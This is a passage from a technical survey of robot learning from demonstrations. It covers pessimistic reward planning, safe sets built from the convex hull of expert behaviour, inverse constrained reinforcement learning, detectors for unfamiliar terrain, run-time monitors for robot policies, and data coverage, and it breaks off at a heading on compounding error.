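Brown and colleagues' objection that worst-case planning is too cautious is common. Lazzati and Metelli also say such planning may be too conservative. Critics make the same complaint about planning for the worst transition probabilities. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls this approach overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. Huang and colleagues, who plan for the worst reward, say this approach produces very pessimistic policies.

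The criticism applies to the dirt-relative robot, which would drive a thousand steps to avoid two steps of mud. It doesn't apply to the maximin robot that crosses the mud, or to the absolute version of BROIL at λ = 0, which entered red despite some evidence against it in the demonstration. Both are also pessimistic about familiar terrain, which makes the unfamiliar terrain look acceptable. Either error is possible under the avoidance condition, depending on how the worst costs compare.

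Giving unlikely rewards less influence is a reasonable response to excessive caution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how several such rules for language-model rewards follow from one formula. It replaces an uncertain score X with

−κ log E[exp(−X/κ)].

The formula approaches the average as κ becomes very large and the worst case as κ approaches 0. If X has a normal distribution, it reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2κ. Hahami and colleagues recommend this simpler version as the default when the developer has only a few reward models, because a sample that small gives poor estimates of finer details of the distribution, such as skew.

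That default can be unreliable for rare disasters. For the muddy route with a 2% chance of scoring −104, κ = 50 gives −11.8 by the exact formula and −9.8 by the simpler one. The long way round scores −10, so the robot avoids the mud under the exact formula but crosses it under the simpler one. At κ = 0.5, the simpler formula gives about −196, far below any score the route could receive. Hahami and colleagues warn about such impossibly low values and suggest using CVaR instead for distributions with many extreme values.

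Each of these rules needs a reference point unless it uses only the average. Lazzati and Metelli prove that minimising the average shortfall is the same as planning with the average reward, so the score of the best policy under each reward no longer matters. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) minimises the largest shortfall, which does depend on that score. When a planner gives bad cases extra influence, adjusting λ, α or κ changes that influence, and the reference point helps determine which cases are bad.

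Research on offline reinforcement learning supports using the behaviour in the data as the reference point. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximises a pessimistic estimate of the agent's advantage over the policy that produced the data. The agent can fall back on that policy, whose advantage over itself is 0, so under the paper's assumptions the learned policy is no worse than the data policy at any setting of the method's main parameter. Scoring the agent in absolute terms gives this guarantee only at some settings. *MAHALO* (2023), which handles both reinforcement learning and imitation, reports that its absolute version was also more sensitive to its settings in experiments. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) similarly defines robustness as requiring one policy to compete with the demonstrator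 under every reward in a class.

The fallback is less useful when the site has changed. The robot can't repeat the expert's 6 steps of dirt at the deployment site, so that drive only provides a score to subtract from each route's score. Suppose the robot must commit to one route. With the 6-step drive as the reference, the worst scores are −3 for the long way round and −4 for crossing the mud, so the robot goes round. With a 5-step drive as the reference and the same consistent set, the worst scores are −3.75 for the long way round and −3 for crossing the mud, so the robot crosses.

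## Safe sets built from what experts did

A planner that works from inferred rewards will cross the mud whenever the detour has a lower inferred reward. Another approach is to infer which limits the expert respected, rather than what the expert wanted. If mud is off limits, the planner will take the detour however long it is.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between a ban and a penalty with two routes. The shorter route passes through a spot that the longer route avoids. The shorter route earns 10 and the longer one earns 9, but the expert takes the longer one. A learner could infer that the spot is banned or that entering it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. Suppose that in a new task the longer route earns only 8. An agent that learned the penalty now enters the spot, because 10 − 1.5 = 8.5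 is more than 8, while an agent that learned the ban still takes the longer route.

### Limits on feature totals

The usual model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds cost functions to the ordinary model, each with a threshold that the expected total cost must not exceed. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume that each cost is linear in the features. If c_j holds the weights of cost j and b_j is its threshold, a policy π respects all n limits when

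c_j·μ(π) ≤ b_j for j = 1, …, n.

Lindner and colleagues call such a policy safe. This meaning of "safe" is narrower than robustness to a wrong reward, so "allowed" is a clearer word here. The limits also apply only to averages, so a robot that crosses 4 steps of grass on half of its drives and none on the others stays within a limit of 2 steps.

The agent knows neither the weights nor the thresholds. It has demonstrations from several experts, who may have had different goals but all respected the same limits. The experts don't have to be good at their tasks.

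Inferring a reward can't always replace inferring the limits. Lindner and colleagues prove this with an agent that has two actions and may take neither more than half the time, so it must choose by a fair coin flip. Any reward that makes the coin flip optimal must value both actions equally. But then always taking the same action is also optimal, which breaks a limit. Adding one shared penalty to every expert's reward doesn't help. If one expert is indifferent between the actions and another prefers the second, both must flip the coin, but no single penalty makes the actions equally good for both experts.

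### Why mixtures of allowed policies are allowed

The method that Lindner and colleagues propose, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), relies on a short argument. Suppose two allowed policies have feature expectations μ₁ and μ₂, and the agent follows the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. For every limit j,

c_j·(λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂) = λ(c_j·μ₁) + (1 − λ)(c_j·μ₂) ≤ b_j,

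because both terms in brackets are at most b_j. The mixture is therefore allowed whatever the weights and thresholds are. The same holds for mixtures of k demonstrated policies π₁, …, π_k, which gives the safe set

S = {π : μ(π) = Σ λ_i μ(π_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1}.

S contains every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the experts' feature expectations. Because membership depends only on these expected feature totals, S can include a route that no expert drove.

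Suppose only grass and gravel might damage the robot, and three experts drove over (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4) steps of them, with grass listed first. The hull is the triangle with these corners. A policy that averages (1, 2) is halfway between the last two experts, so the demonstrations certify it. A policy that averages (1.5, 2) is outside the triangle, beyond the side where 2·grass + gravel = 4.

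To plan a new task, a program converts the sides of the hull into linear inequalities and passes them, along with the new reward, to a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that S is as large as it can be without further assumptions. The sides of the hull could be the experts' actual limits, since every demonstration respects them. Any policy outside the hull would then break at least one limit. The experts could even have been optimal under these limits, for instance if they were indifferent between all allowed policies. The data can't rule this out, so no method could certify a policy outside the hull from the data alone.

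The designer can enlarge the set by assuming more. Without the (0, 0) drive, the hull would be only the line from (2, 0) to (0, 4), and a drive that avoided both terrains would be uncertified, because the experts might have had to cross a minimum amount of grass or gravel. If the designer assumes that less grass and gravel can never be worse, the whole triangle is certified again.

### Uncertified policies may still be allowed

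If we add mud, which has a total of 0 in all three drives, the hull is still the same flat triangle, with every point at zero mud. It therefore certifies no policy that might enter mud, even one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a single step in it. (Lindner and colleagues' software allows a small tolerance for numerical reasons.) Failing to certify a policy does not prove that it breaks a limit, as the table shows.

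| Expected grass, gravel, mud | In the safe set | Limits that fit the drives and forbid it | Limits that fit the drives and allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | Yes | None | All that fit |
| 1.5, 2, 0 | No | 2·grass + gravel ≤ 4 | Grass ≤ 2, gravel ≤ 4 |
| 0, 0, 2 | No | Mud ≤ 0 | Grass ≤ 2, gravel ≤ 4 |

Demonstrations can sometimes prove that a policy is unsafe, if every expert did the best that the limits allowed. Suppose one expert drove over 2 steps of grass and another over none. If the first expert's reward is linear and favours 2 steps over 0, then 3 steps would have been better still, so a limit must have ruled them out. In general, Lindner and colleagues prove that a policy breaks a limit if, for some expert i,

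μ(π) = μ(π_i) + Σ_{j≠i} α_j (μ(π_i) − μ(π_j)), with every α_j > 0.

The proof also requires each expert's reward to differ between at least two of the demonstrations. With the three drives above, the formula yields only negative totals of grass or gravel, so it doesn't prove any real policy unsafe. The policy that averages (1.5, 2) is therefore undecided.

Every difference in the sum is 0 for mud, so the formula can never prove that a policy that enters mud is unsafe. These policies all remain undecided, no matter how many drives the experts record at sites without mud. Lindner and colleagues suggest using undecided policies to choose which demonstrations to request next.

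At the deployment site, the detour has no grass, gravel or mud, so the safe set includes it. The muddy route isn't certified, so the robot takes the detour, however long it is. This works only if the designer leaves dirt off the list of features that might do harm. If dirt is on the list, the original expert's drive over 6 steps of dirt doesn't certify the detour, which has 10, and the robot has no certified route.

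A feature that never varies causes a similar problem. If every expert crossed exactly 2 steps of gravel, the hull would certify only policies that average 2 steps of gravel, whereas reward inference would leave gravel's weight undetermined.

### What can break the guarantee

A single demonstration that breaks a limit invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the true limit is 2·grass + gravel ≤ 4, and a fourth expert carelessly drives over 4 steps of grass. The hull now reaches (4, 0) and certifies the policy that averages (1.5, 2), which scores 5 against a limit of 4. Nothing in the hull shows that one of its corners is a mistake. Slow or roundabout driving doesn't invalidate the guarantee, so CoCoRL can use experts that reward inference could accommodate only with a lot of slack. But someone has to check that every expert stayed within the limits.

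As in worst-case planning, the features must also capture whatever causes the harm. If the designer leaves mud off the list, the muddy route has feature totals of (0, 0), which are in the hull, so the route counts as safe.

The agent has to estimate each expert's feature expectations from recorded drives, and errors can make the hull extend too far. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many drives are needed to keep any excess over a limit small with high probability. Their proof leaves out a square when it applies McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on random error, so the formula can underestimate the number needed. A stricter method keeps only the policies that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the feature expectations, but with few drives there may be no such policies.

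Even if every policy in a safe set obeys the limits, the set can be too small to be useful. If the experts are optimal, the rewards are linear and the new tasks resemble the experts' tasks, the best certified policy eventually becomes as good as the best allowed one, but this can take many demonstrations. If the set of allowed policies has 10 corners, the bound requires about 1,060 demonstrations to reduce the chance of any loss to 5%.

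### The gridworld and intersection experiments

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 gridworlds with 20 goal squares and 10 restricted squares. Four constraints limited how often the agent could visit the restricted squares. They compared CoCoRL with three forms of reward inference, which added a reward inferred from the experts' behaviour to the new task's reward. They also compared it with an idealised imitator that copied whichever demonstrated policy scored best on the new task.

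Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently respected the limits, and its reward approached the best allowed value as the number of demonstrations grew. It did so even when the goals moved, and when the agent's actions, 20% of which had been random during training, became fully reliable. The imitator matched CoCoRL until the actions changed, but then it broke the limits. The reward-inference methods generally broke them in all three settings, including the version that knew each expert's true reward. (When neither the goals nor the actions changed, two of these methods did respect the limits after many demonstrations, but they earned less than they could have.)

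The second test used a simulated four-way intersection, with five random seeds. The limits covered speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. They were fairly loose, allowing a policy to speed in up to 20% of steps and be in a collision in up to 5%. In one version, the simulated experts only turned left or right, and the agent then had to drive straight. In another, the surrounding traffic changed from very defensive to very aggressive.

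CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits in both versions, but the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. With fewer, the hull was often so small that the optimiser, which searches largely at random, found no policy inside it. The car then stood still before the intersection and earned a reward of 0. Standing still is harmless in this simulator but may not be elsewhere. Reward inference earned a decent reward and avoided most crashes, because crashes also reduced the reward. But its policies broke limits that conflicted with the reward, such as those on speed and distance. They broke limits much more often when the task changed, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

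The experts never reached a goal straight ahead, but the safe set still allowed the agent to do so because the researchers built the hull from the four hazard features only. They say that using all the features would take more varied demonstrations to show that the others are harmless. One of those others was reaching the goal straight ahead. Had they included it, its total would have been 0 in every demonstration, like mud's, and the hull would have certified no policy that reached the new goal. The successful transfer therefore depended on the researchers knowing in advance that driving straight on is harmless.

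*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) argues that the convex hull makes the learner replay old behaviour, so it may do very badly on new tasks. This objection is fair when there are many features, but it is weaker when there are only a few hazard features, because very different behaviour can then have the same feature totals.

### Looking for the fewest constraints

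Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead treats behaviour as allowed unless a constraint is needed to explain what the expert did. It usually assumes that the expert's reward is known, and looks for constraints that explain why the expert passed up options with higher reward. Many different sets of constraints could explain this, so a common rule, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to keep only the smallest set that does.

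*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the expert is noisily rational, as in Bayesian reward inference, and never takes a forbidden route. Forbidding a route the expert didn't take makes the remaining routes more likely, including the expert's. The likelihood is therefore highest if the learner forbids every route the expert didn't take.

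To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints and add them one at a time. At each step, the algorithm bans the state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the most probability without eliminating any demonstration. It stops when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

Suppose the known reward at the training site is −1 per step. The expert's dirt route then scores −6 and the grass route −4, so without constraints an expert with β = 1 would take the dirt route only 12% of the time. Banning grass raises this to 100%, so the algorithm adds that ban. It never bans mud, because the training site has no mud and the ban would eliminate no route. At the deployment site, the robot therefore crosses the mud, which takes 6 steps instead of 10. The safe set, built from the same evidence, forbids this crossing because it excludes whatever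 the experts didn't show.

A similar omission appeared in Scobee and Sastry's own test, on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found several true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm located the middle of the obstacle but not all of it, and added three constraints where the floor was clear. With a lower stopping threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but probably also added more false constraints.

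Later methods often replace the list of bans with a neural network. Liu and colleagues explain that the network estimates whether each action is allowed in each state, and that an extra term in training discourages it from forbidding too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues report that earlier methods often still forbade everything the expert hadn't done. A learner that explores randomly visits every reachable state, and the easiest way to tell it apart from the expert is to forbid all the states that only the learner visits.

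To address this, they combine demonstrations of different tasks that share the same constraints. In a simulated maze, a network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. A network trained on all ten approximately recovered the real walls. But if no policy can reach mud at any training site, the value the network assigns to mud doesn't affect the fit, and the same tie remains.

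### Results from 2025 and 2026

A learned constraint may also rule out more than its designer supposes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids trees in a forest. A good driver avoids both the trees and any combination of position and speed that makes a crash inevitable. Demonstrations can't show whether the driver was trying to avoid only the trees or those states as well, because both aims lead to the same driving. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, which includes the states where a crash is inevitable. That set depends on how the expert's vehicle moves, so it would be too small for a vehicle with worse brakes. This qualifies the claim by Liu and colleagues that a ban, unlike a penalty, doesn't depend on how the environment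 works.

Other recent methods aim to reduce the data needed or to work without a known reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal points for the expert's next demonstration, to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by the experts' apparent preferences and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with constraints shared by all groups. Like CoCoRL, it can therefore learn from experts with different, unknown goals.

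In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn forbidden regions from safe demonstrations alone. Their method learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then slightly changes the expert's actions in simulation. If a changed demonstration earns more reward, the method treats it as forbidden, because an optimal expert would have chosen it if it had been allowed. The method needs a known reward and an accurate model of how the robot moves.

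In four simulated mazes, the regions that the method marked as forbidden had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, which also used data that might include violations, reached 0.425. Each method had to mark 15% of every maze, so the scores mainly reflect how well it located the forbidden region, not how well it estimated the region's size. In five harder control tasks, policies trained with the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with the earlier one, but still had some. In the task with a simulated four-legged robot, violating steps fell from about 82 per 1,000 to 15.

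The changed actions always start from states in the demonstrations. They can show that an expert was avoiding a nearby obstacle, but if the site has no mud, none of them leads into mud.

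## Recognising terrain the expert never met

A planner can avoid mud only if the robot recognises it. If the robot's classifier labels mud as dirt, the muddy route looks like a shorter drive over dirt, so almost any planner takes it. The robots in Lavaland made this kind of mistake with unlabelled lava. A similar error occurred when Triest and colleagues tested their off-road vehicle on a snowy course. One of the systems they compared, which calculated costs from the predicted shape and type of the terrain, didn't distinguish the traffic cones well enough from the tall vegetation beside them, and set the cost of driving there too low.

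### What can be new about terrain

Sometimes only the value of a feature is new. Suppose the expert drove on slopes of up to 10 degrees and the robot meets one of 25 degrees. The robot measures the slope correctly, so it can recognise that the slope is new by comparing it with the range in the data.

A combination of familiar values can also be new. If the expert drove on flat wet grass and on dry grassy slopes, a wet grassy slope is unfamiliar even though each measurement is within its usual range. A detector has to evaluate the features together to flag this.

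The hardest case is a property that the features don't record. If a dry crust over deep mud gives the robot the same measurements as dirt, no score calculated from those measurements can distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. They note that acting can supply the missing evidence, since a small push reveals how an object responds to force.

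*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), an off-road navigation system, handles two sources of uncertainty separately. The first is that patches of ground that look identical can differ in traction, the ratio of the speed the robot achieves to the speed it commands. More data won't remove this variation, so the system learns a distribution of traction values and plans with the low ones. The second is ground unlike the training data, which the system avoids because its predicted distribution may be wrong there. Crusted mud could defeat both measures because it looks like dirt the robot has seen. If the robot never drove over crusted mud in training, the distribution for dirt doesn't include the mud's low traction.

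### How the detectors work

One approach is to estimate how common the input was in the training data. EVORA's input is a patch of terrain heights and terrain labels, which a network reduces to a short vector z while learning to predict traction. A second network, called a normalising flow, estimates the probability density p(z). The confidence score is

g = (p(z) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the training data. A threshold of 0 flags only terrain less typical than anything in training, and a higher threshold flags more. The terrain labels are the weak point. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail when a new site looks too different, for instance because of the light or the season, since the labels may then be wrong. Those are also conditions in which a robot needs the detector.

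Distance is a simpler measure of the same thing. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, a monitor for robot arms, take 128 numbers from the part of the policy that processes images, compress them, and fit a single bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations. The score is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)),

which measures how far z is from the average m, relative to the usual spread Σ in that direction. A cut-off on this distance could come from the demonstrations, though TAIL-Safe combines the score with others first. A single bell curve can fail badly if the data form clusters. If dirt has z near −1 and grass has z near 1, the average is 0, and mud with z = 0 would get a better score than either.

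Reconstruction error can be used to flag unfamiliar terrain without an explicit probability distribution. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Schmid, Atha and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain*, trained one on camera images but counted errors only on ground that the vehicle's wheels went on to cross. Ground that the network rebuilds poorly is probably unlike anything the vehicle has driven on. The researchers set the error threshold for high-risk ground using images with hand-labelled ground and vegetation. The method flagged about 60% of shadowed ground as high-risk, making shadows a major source of false alarms. It is likely to miss an unfamiliar surface that is easy to rebuild, as smooth brown mud might be.

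An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The score is how much their outputs vary, on the assumption that the networks agree where the data determine the answer and diverge elsewhere. A designer can set the threshold just above the usual variation on familiar data. Ahmed and Begum tested this with five copies of a robot-arm policy. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. They were predicting failures in a familiar setting, so ensembles may do better at noticing new terrain.

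Evidential networks output a prediction and an estimate of the evidence behind it in one pass. In EVORA, the evidence n is proportional to the density p(z), and the traction distribution is a weighted average of the network's prediction, with weight n, and a uniform distribution. With 20 possible traction values, the uniform distribution has a weight of 20, so the network's prediction makes up 90% of the result at n = 180 and none of it at n = 0. A designer can use a minimum n as the threshold.

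Other evidential networks output the evidence directly, without estimating a density. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for climbing stairs, explains why these networks can be overconfident. They learn how uncertain to be from the size of their errors on the training data, so nothing forces their uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs where their errors are much larger.

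Conformal prediction can set a threshold for any of these scores. The designer calculates the score on n familiar patches held back from training, sorts the results, and uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. With 199 patches and α = 5%, this is the 190th. If a new patch comes from the same distribution as the held-back ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover misses, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar patches such as mud, and it stops holding for false alarms if the familiar terrain changes, for example after rain. Online versions keep adjusting the threshold during deployment, but Dong and colleagues note that for their robot this would require someone to supply the correct path as it climbs.

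### False alarms and misses

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 on both dirt and mud, with a mean of 0 on dirt and 2 on mud. The robot treats any step that scores above a threshold as unfamiliar.

| Threshold | False alarm on a step of dirt | Miss on a step of mud | At least one false alarm on the long way round | Both steps of mud missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
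| 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 82% | 3% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 40% | 13% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 9% | 40% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the robot will often treat both routes as blocked, because the long way round has 10 steps. The last two columns are calculated as if errors on different steps were independent. In practice, neighbouring patches look alike, so a detector that misses one step of mud will probably miss the next. If the errors always occurred together, the chance of missing both steps at the middle threshold would be 36% rather than 13%.

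The designer can measure the false-alarm rate on familiar terrain, but measuring the miss rate requires examples of mud. Schmid and colleagues had labelled examples of what they wanted to flag, and chose the threshold that minimised

√((miss rate)² + (false-alarm rate)²).

In the example above, this rule would set the threshold close to 1.00, making a false alarm on the long way round very likely. On the real data, it gave thresholds of 0.106 for one site and 0.436 for the other, so a threshold tuned at one site could be badly wrong at another.

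The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the robot responds. Cai and colleagues trained EVORA on data from one forest and tested it in a simulation of another, on two routes chosen to be difficult. Raising the threshold increased the success rate by up to 30%, but the robot took longer to reach the goal. Penalising flagged terrain gave faster routes than treating it as impassable, with a similar success rate.

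### Learning from the vehicle's own tracks

A vehicle's tracks are evidence of where it can drive, and nobody has to label them. Schmid and colleagues drove a Polaris RZR, a four-wheeled off-road vehicle, and collected 2,000 images from about 20 km of driving at each of two sites in California, the Arroyo Seco and the Mojave Desert. Software projected the wheels' path over the next four seconds into each image and removed any part hidden behind bushes or rocks.

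The best result came from a model trained in the Mojave and tested in the Arroyo Seco. It classified 85.1% of the ground as low-risk and 81.1% of the vegetation as high-risk, with an AUROC of 0.888. But transfer in the other direction was poor. Models trained in the Arroyo Seco had an AUROC of at most 0.83 when tested in the Arroyo Seco, and between 0.54 and 0.60 when tested in the Mojave.

These figures mostly concern features that the driver avoided, such as the vegetation in the training images. A detector trained only on the vehicle's tracks can't distinguish this vegetation from mud that the driver never met, because the vehicle drove over neither. To single out mud, the detector would need to learn from everything the camera recorded during the drives. Tracks are also a poor record of what the driver avoided, because a vehicle is too narrow to cover most of the harmless ground around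 it.

Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (*FLINT*, 2026) compared ways to handle this last problem. They trained versions of a small network on recordings of an all-terrain vehicle, then ran each version for about 1.1 km over the same route on a Clearpath Husky, a small wheeled robot with one camera. One version learned only from the strip the vehicle had driven on. Two others extended the "drivable" label from that strip to the rest of the same surface, one using image segments and the other using clusters of similar patches. A fourth learned from labels people had drawn on other images.

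| Source of labels | Autonomous driving | Interventions | Longest stretch without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven strip only | 87.5% | 8 | 197 m |
| Spread by image segment | 99.0% | 3 | 398 m |
| Spread by cluster | 97.7% | 3 | 810 m |
| Human labels | 96.3% | 7 | 280 m |

Bonilla and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two rows to spreading the labels. The two versions also treated undriven ground differently, which probably contributed. The first version learned that randomly chosen patches outside the strip were not drivable, while the segment version left undriven surfaces unlabelled unless they were sky. The comparison with human labels is weak evidence because it rests on 3 interventions against 7 on one route on one day, and the human-label version scored best on a standard set of images.

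Spreading labels adds the assumption that surfaces that look alike are equally safe. In the segment version, a whole segment counts as drivable once the driven strip covers 5% of it, and "mud" is one of the segment types. An all-terrain vehicle that crossed the edge of a muddy patch would therefore cause the entire patch to be labelled drivable. Bonilla and colleagues warn that labels reflect the abilities of the vehicle that made them, so brush that a heavy vehicle crushed would look drivable to a smaller robot that can't crush it. They credit their results to labels from the robot's own platform, but the recordings came from a different vehicle, so the warning also applies to the Husky.

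Cai and colleagues tested unfamiliar terrain more directly. They trained EVORA on five minutes of walking data from Spot, a four-legged robot, then sent the robot through an area with much taller vegetation than any in the training data. A detector with its threshold set to 0 flagged unfamiliar terrain. The robot completed six trials without help when it avoided the flagged vegetation, and it reached the goal sooner than it did without the detector, when it got stuck and people had to steer it out.

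### Monitors for learned policies

A robot arm or a stair-climbing robot often has only a policy that turns sensor readings into actions, with no map of terrain costs. A run-time monitor checks the situation or the proposed action while the policy runs.

TAIL-Safe checks every action of an arm that picks up objects. It scores whether the object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations (the distance score described earlier), and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network combines the scores with weights that change during the task, because the gripper has to block the camera's view at the moment of grasping. With equal weights, the monitor classified every successful run as unsafe. The combined score h must stay above 0 until the task is finished, so a second network learns

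Q(s, a) = min(h(s, a), γ·Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Q therefore estimates the lowest score still to come, and when it falls below 0 the monitor adjusts the action.

Learning Q required examples of failure. Ahmed and Begum generated them in a visual simulation built from 100 photographs, in which they moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise to the policy. About 40% of some 500 runs per task failed. In tests with the same range of disturbances, two tasks succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs without the monitor and in all runs with it, including 50 runs of each task on a real arm. (One of the real-arm figures, 25% of 50 runs, isn't a whole number of runs, so there must be an error in the rate or the count.)

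On held-out data, the rate of unsafe actions passed as safe was 0.84%, and the rate of safe actions flagged as unsafe was 1.58%. At 20 actions per second, the robot would get a false alarm about every three seconds on average. This is acceptable because each alarm triggers only a small correction, but it would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the robot and called a person.

These error rates apply to disturbances like those in the simulation. When Ahmed and Begum moved objects further than 5 cm or turned them by more than 30 degrees, the monitor's predictions became unreliable. A monitor that learns from examples also has limited coverage, and outside it a score indicating safety is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

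ELLIPSE predicts the next five points the robot should walk through on a staircase, each with an ellipse meant to contain the correct point 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues trained it on 21 staircases and tested it on 4 others. They created extra training examples by calculating what the laser scanner would have recorded from slightly different positions and pairing each calculated scan with a path back to the expert's route.

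To correct overconfidence, the researchers measured how often ellipses of different sizes contained the correct point on two of the test staircases, resized the ellipses to match, and checked them on the other two. When a network was trained without the extra examples and corrected on ordinary demonstrations, ellipses meant to contain the correct point 90% of the time did so only 49% to 73% of the time, depending on how far ahead the point was. With the extra examples in both training and correction, the figure was 84% to 92%. An online conformal method also came close to 90%, but it needed the correct points during the test.

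Over the four staircases, the robot needed 1 intervention with the extra examples and 8 without. The planner ignored the ellipses in this comparison, so the improvement came from better predictions rather than from recognising bad ones. In separate tests, a planner that gave less weight to uncertain points and retained earlier confident ones kept the robot closer to the middle of the stairs. The robot still hit obstacles when this planner used the network trained without the extra examples, which predicted wrong points with high confidence.

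### What coverage means for large robot policies

Designers of large robot policies can't list every feature in the training data, so they usually measure coverage by testing the policy in new places and with new objects. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports a power law relating performance on new objects and environments to the number of different ones in training. Amirian and colleagues note that the benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs.

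In a 2025 experiment, Black and colleagues trained household robots on data from between 3 and 104 locations while keeping the amount of data constant. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, it came close to that of a policy trained in the test homes.

Objects show a similar pattern. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) reports tests of 76 policies, each on 16 unseen objects in an unseen environment, with 480 trials per policy. Each policy receives a box marking the object to handle. Training on more varied objects improved scores at every amount of data and reduced the demonstrations needed per object, but each additional object helped less than the one before.

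Removing the last few failures therefore takes a lot of data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* predicts that a score of 0.99 on one task, putting a computer mouse in its place, would take 1,191 pairings of environments and objects. The exact number is doubtful because it comes from extending a curve fitted to six points far beyond the 32 pairings in the experiment.

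The kind of variety also matters. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), going from 100 environments to 10,000 raised success under changed camera perspectives from 0.27 to 0.43. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 variations of each recorded state raised it from 0.38 to 0.48. Quadrupling the variations gave more than half the improvement of a hundredfold increase in environments.

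These success rates are averages over the test places and objects, so a policy that succeeds in 90% of new kitchens still needs a way to detect when it is in one of the other 10%.

### Does broad pretraining remove the problem?

A network trained on a huge collection of images has probably processed many pictures of mud, so no terrain might be truly unfamiliar to a robot built on it. A result from Bonilla and colleagues gives this some support. They left a pretrained image network unchanged and trained only a small addition, less than 1% of its size, and the resulting robot drove 99% of its route autonomously.

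*Watch Your STEPP* (Ægidius, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues, 2025) used DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to describe ground that people had walked on, and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct those descriptions. It then measured how accurately the autoencoder identified walkable ground in 500 hand-labelled forest images.

| Training data | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 55,580 | 80.3% |
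| Indoor laboratory | 5,384 | 43.8% |
| Forest and laboratory | 60,964 | 76.9% |
| Simulated environments | 26,954 | 68.4% |
| All of these | 87,918 | 83.5% |

The pretrained network was the same every time, so the differences come from the walking data. The laboratory set was much smaller, which may explain part of its low score, but adding it to the forest data also made the result worse. Ægidius and colleagues chose the best threshold for each training set, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the differences either.

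Pretrained policies have a similar limitation. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, start with policies that already succeed at some new tasks and find that they typically need further practice to be reliable. Practising on more varied tasks can improve performance on unpractised tasks, but the researchers call generalisation to arbitrary tasks unrealistic and require the practice and test tasks to be related.

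Pretraining helps most with recognition. It may let a robot distinguish mud from dirt when its features would otherwise not have separated them. Gao and colleagues caution that recognising a new cup doesn't establish how to grip it. Similarly, even after the robot correctly identifies the strip as mud, the expert's drives are still consistent with any weight on mud from −1 to 1.

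## Drifting away from the states the expert visited

A robot can also reach unfamiliar states at a site with no mud. Suppose the expert always kept to the middle of a dirt track, and a policy cloned from those drives steers slightly too far left. The robot ends up near the edge of the track, where the recordings contain no examples, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it further out. Researchers call this compounding error. The robot's own mistakes lead it to unfamiliar states, even though the terrain and the reward haven't changed.

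### How fast errors compound

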